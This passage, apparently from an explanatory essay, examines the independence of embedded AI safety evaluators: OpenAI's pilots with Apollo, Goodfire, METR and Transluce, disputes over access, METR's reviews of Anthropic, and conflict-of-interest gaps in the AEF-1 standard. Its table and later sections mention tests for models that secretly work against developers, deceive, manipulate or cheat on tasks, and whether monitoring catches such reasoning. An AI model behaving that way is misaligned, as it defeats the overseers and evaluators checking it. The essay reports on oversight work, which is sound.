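Six days later more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of several organisations that hoped to do the evaluating. These staff had an interest in the outcome, but they were also asking for rules that would bind their own employers. Under the letter's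 conditions, an evaluator may not have other significant business with the developer it examines, and its pay may not depend on what it finds.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Goodfire is a start-up that studies what happens inside AI models, and the other three specialise in testing how models behave. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards good results.

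| Evaluator | What it examines | What it gets to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, and some of OpenAI's researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | The models' internals, which it analyses with its own software |
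| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

None of the four aims to measure how often OpenAI's models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They are mainly looking for models that deceive or disobey, which customers don't want either. A bad finding could still delay a profitable product, so OpenAI has a conflict of interest here too. But the pilots won't show whether commercial pressure has made its models too permissive.

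Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can choose what to look for within the training run and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

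Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

Apollo and Transluce have both described what they may publish. Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI must formally confirm anything an employee tells Apollo before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish the fact independently.

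Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, Apollo could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could still report that it had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitoring had been off.

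Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a model is still internal, so this restriction could keep the most important results from the public.

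Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal to the committee about access or redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* classes the OpenAI Foundation with the AI developers because substantially the same people govern the foundation and OpenAI. The committee may well act on an unfavorable report, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, not an outside regulator.

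These terms are better than earlier ones. Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that its contracts required outside testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep the terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce have now published many of their terms, and both can tell readers when a restriction affects a conclusion. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

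### The argument over access

The agreements still fall well short of what the open letter's signatories wanted:

| Condition in the open letter | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| The evaluator has no other significant business with the developer | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators cover a range of risks | Four evaluators, whose first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards |
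| The redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security and privacy | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and sure of their funding | Transluce can appeal to a board committee, but OpenAI decides whether to widen its access |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | Evaluators see selected models and records |

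Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report may therefore keep quiet.

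OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and could request official statements about things they had learnt informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, said OpenAI was giving access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

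OpenAI has some good reasons for caution. Its unreleased models and training methods are valuable, and an internal chat system contains much that is unrelated to safety. Two of the four evaluators also have financial links to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. The open letter allows exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. But none of this explains why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and then offered less in November. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, made under an agreement called the White House Accord.

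In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at the evaluator Apollo, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale said Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it had been asked to assess.

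The November announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. OpenAI had promised access to selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, and had asked Apollo to check four claims, including one about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Access to one part of one model's training would hardly be enough to settle that claim. However, the promise covered only the first stage of the work, and words such as "selected" and "relevant" gave OpenAI wide discretion over what to share. The two sides were still negotiating when the dispute became public, so Apollo may still get more access.

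Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It could accept poor terms or learn nothing from inside OpenAI. Accepting gave Apollo a chance to improve the terms, but it also let OpenAI say that independent evaluators were working inside the company.

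### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic made its pledge on embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. In late November Mowshowitz still described Anthropic's plan as a pledge, and NPR had reported only that the company said it would set up a programme. However, Anthropic has let METR examine some of its safety claims.

In October METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks from its own models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out such goals in the models, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher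 risk if there were one.

Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without private access, METR would have overestimated that monitoring. Readers never saw the examples, but METR could still tell them that the missing evidence was unfavorable. This is why Apollo and Transluce were right to insist on being able to explain their restrictions.

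In November METR published a second assessment, this one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that the findings worried people in the field, who feared that the leading companies were getting close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so METR had reason to expect investors to read its conclusions.

These reviews are evidence of METR's independence, because an evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published them. But METR might have been harsher if it didn't need Anthropic's cooperation, and nobody has a comparison that would show this. Economists could detect bias in drug trials because different companies had paid for trials of the same drugs. OpenAI has given its four evaluators mostly different questions, so their reports will offer few such comparisons. Having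 METR repeat a random part of Apollo's work would help, as the spot checks did in Gujarat.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the Forum's standard, and its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR and Transluce have both used it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Its main rules on conflicts of interest are these:

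- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
- A checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

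Transluce's policy, written to comply with AEF-1, allows it to accept payment from a developer for an evaluation, but it must disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same. As of November it had never carried out a paid evaluation. Anyone at Transluce who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, cannot evaluate that developer's systems. The same applies if the interest belongs to a spouse or dependant.

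### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed criticism of the Forum is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. It traces the money and people behind the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all its details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

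The network is small and close-knit. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company. These ties are not improper, since a new field has few experts and they tend to know one another. But one member's favourable opinion of another's work is less reassuring than a stranger's would be. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bak-Coleman treats as an exception, has a different background from most members.

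People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the standard ignores what other fields have learnt about conflicts of interest. In an invented example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator with money from their father, who invested in the company. He evaluates the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there, and he writes a favourable report and takes the job. AEF-1's checklist has no specific question that would reveal any of this.

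That is true of the checklist, but the general rule on disclosing potential conflicts covers most of the facts in the story. A conscientious evaluator would disclose the sister, the father and the job offer, but one who preferred not to could answer every specific question truthfully and hope nobody asked about the rest.

Past employment is the clearest gap. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the four years before submission, whereas AEF-1's checklist covers only jobs held during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on its model GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating it.

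Former employees are also useful to an evaluator, because they know where a company's records are and which of its claims to doubt. A ban on hiring them would make evaluations worse. The Forum could solve most of the problem by adding a few words to the checklist to cover the past four years and any job under discussion. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

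Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held in it. That looks like an oversight. Two American heart associations use a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

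Two further objections are harder to meet. An evaluator may soften its report so that the developer will invite it back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. The standard also lets donors to evaluators hold stakes in AI companies without disclosure. Better drafting could fix the rule on donors' stakes, at least on paper, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access.

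### The evaluators' own interests

Transluce's published finances show how the donor problem works. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees provided 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and owns no shares in them.

Donations can create a conflict of interest even if no donor makes a threat. If the donations come from wealth held in Anthropic shares, the amount that employees can give depends partly on the share price. If the shares fell by a fifth and donations fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 6.4% of its revenue (a fifth of 32%), a painful loss but one it could survive. The risk is greater if a few people give most of the money, because offending one donor could then reduce revenue more than a fall in the share price would. Transluce's policy lists the percentages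 but not the number of donors.

The policy also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A donor who left Anthropic last year and kept their shares has much the same interest in its success, but their donation would not count toward the 32%. This gap resembles the one Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist, and Transluce could close it in the same way. The remaining 62% of revenue may also include money from charities whose founders invest in AI, the chain of funding that the first post described.

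These donations could make Transluce harsher on OpenAI, because Transluce's largest known group of industry donors works for Anthropic, a competitor, and might welcome harsh findings. The concern that evaluators are too soft on the companies they examine applies more to a Transluce report on Anthropic. There is no sign that the donations have influenced any result, and people who give their own money to have AI companies scrutinised may want the scrutiny to be real.

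Goodfire has ties to both companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, but the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI considered buying the start-up for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, and Altman spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

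The investment gives Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, and the chance of another offer gives it a reason to please OpenAI. There is no reason to think these incentives cancel out. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have repeated the Promptfoo deal and owned people who could have judged it from outside. Goodfire's refusal is evidence that it values its independence, or at least expects to be worth more. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that work is more like a supplier's than an auditor's, and OpenAI should not count it as an independent assessment.

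Apollo is an evaluator that also sells safeguards. Its website promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and one of the four claims it is checking at OpenAI is that monitoring would detect a model's reasoning about working against its developers. If Apollo finds that monitoring would miss this reasoning, that could help it sell monitoring. Cisco has the same kind of interest when it warns of hackers. Apollo could also have the opposite incentive, because AI developers might buy its product.

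Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme against their developers. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming, so it may have to judge methods it helped to test, which accountants call a self-review threat. But Apollo's public complaint in December risked annoying a research partner and potential customer, and few organisations would take that risk if they cared only about sales.

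METR's second review of Anthropic involved a more personal conflict of interest, because one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, and readers know about the job talks only because METR chose to disclose them separately. The assessor could have influenced what METR examined, although the findings offer some reassurance because they were unlikely to impress an employer. The simplest solution would have been to replace the assessor or keep them away from the conclusions.

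### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure works best when a conflict belongs to one person and the evaluator has someone else who can do the work. Past jobs, talks about a future job and a spouse's shares are all conflicts of this kind. The evaluator can take the person off the project, and readers can object if it doesn't. Adding a four-year look-back to AEF-1 would take almost no effort and would catch most of the individual cases that Bak-Coleman found.

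Ties between organisations are harder to manage, because the evaluator can't recuse itself from its own report. If Goodfire discloses Anthropic's stake, readers can be suspicious of any comparison it makes between OpenAI and Anthropic and still use its technical findings about a single model. Disclosure is workable for a minority investment, but it would not be enough if a developer or its competitor controlled the evaluator, which AEF-1 should prohibit.

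Evaluators that rely on donations from AI companies' employees need another source of funding. Disclosing that 32% of Transluce's money came from Anthropic's employees doesn't tell readers how far to discount a report, and doctors have the same problem with disclosures in drug trials. Transluce also can't easily give up a third of its income. A levy on all developers would let evaluators survive without donors who own AI shares. Even limiting donations from any one company's current and former staff to, say, 10% of an evaluator's revenue would help, though today that might just leave Transluce smaller.

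Evaluators would still depend on AI companies for access even if someone else paid them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, yet OpenAI approves the pilot's staff, selects the models and decides whether to grant any further request. The six-week pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while it negotiates the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. It can disclose this, but every other embedded evaluator is in the same position, and readers have no independent report to consult instead.

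Only a right of access would remove that pressure. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators is borrowed from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant can't shut them out over a report it dislikes. The European Commission has a similar power over AI models on paper, while Apollo, METR and Transluce rely on OpenAI's goodwill and on the embarrassment it would suffer if they withdrew. A legal right of access would also need the rules on individuals' conflicts of interest that AEF-1 lacks, because a government inspector can also be discussing a job with the company.
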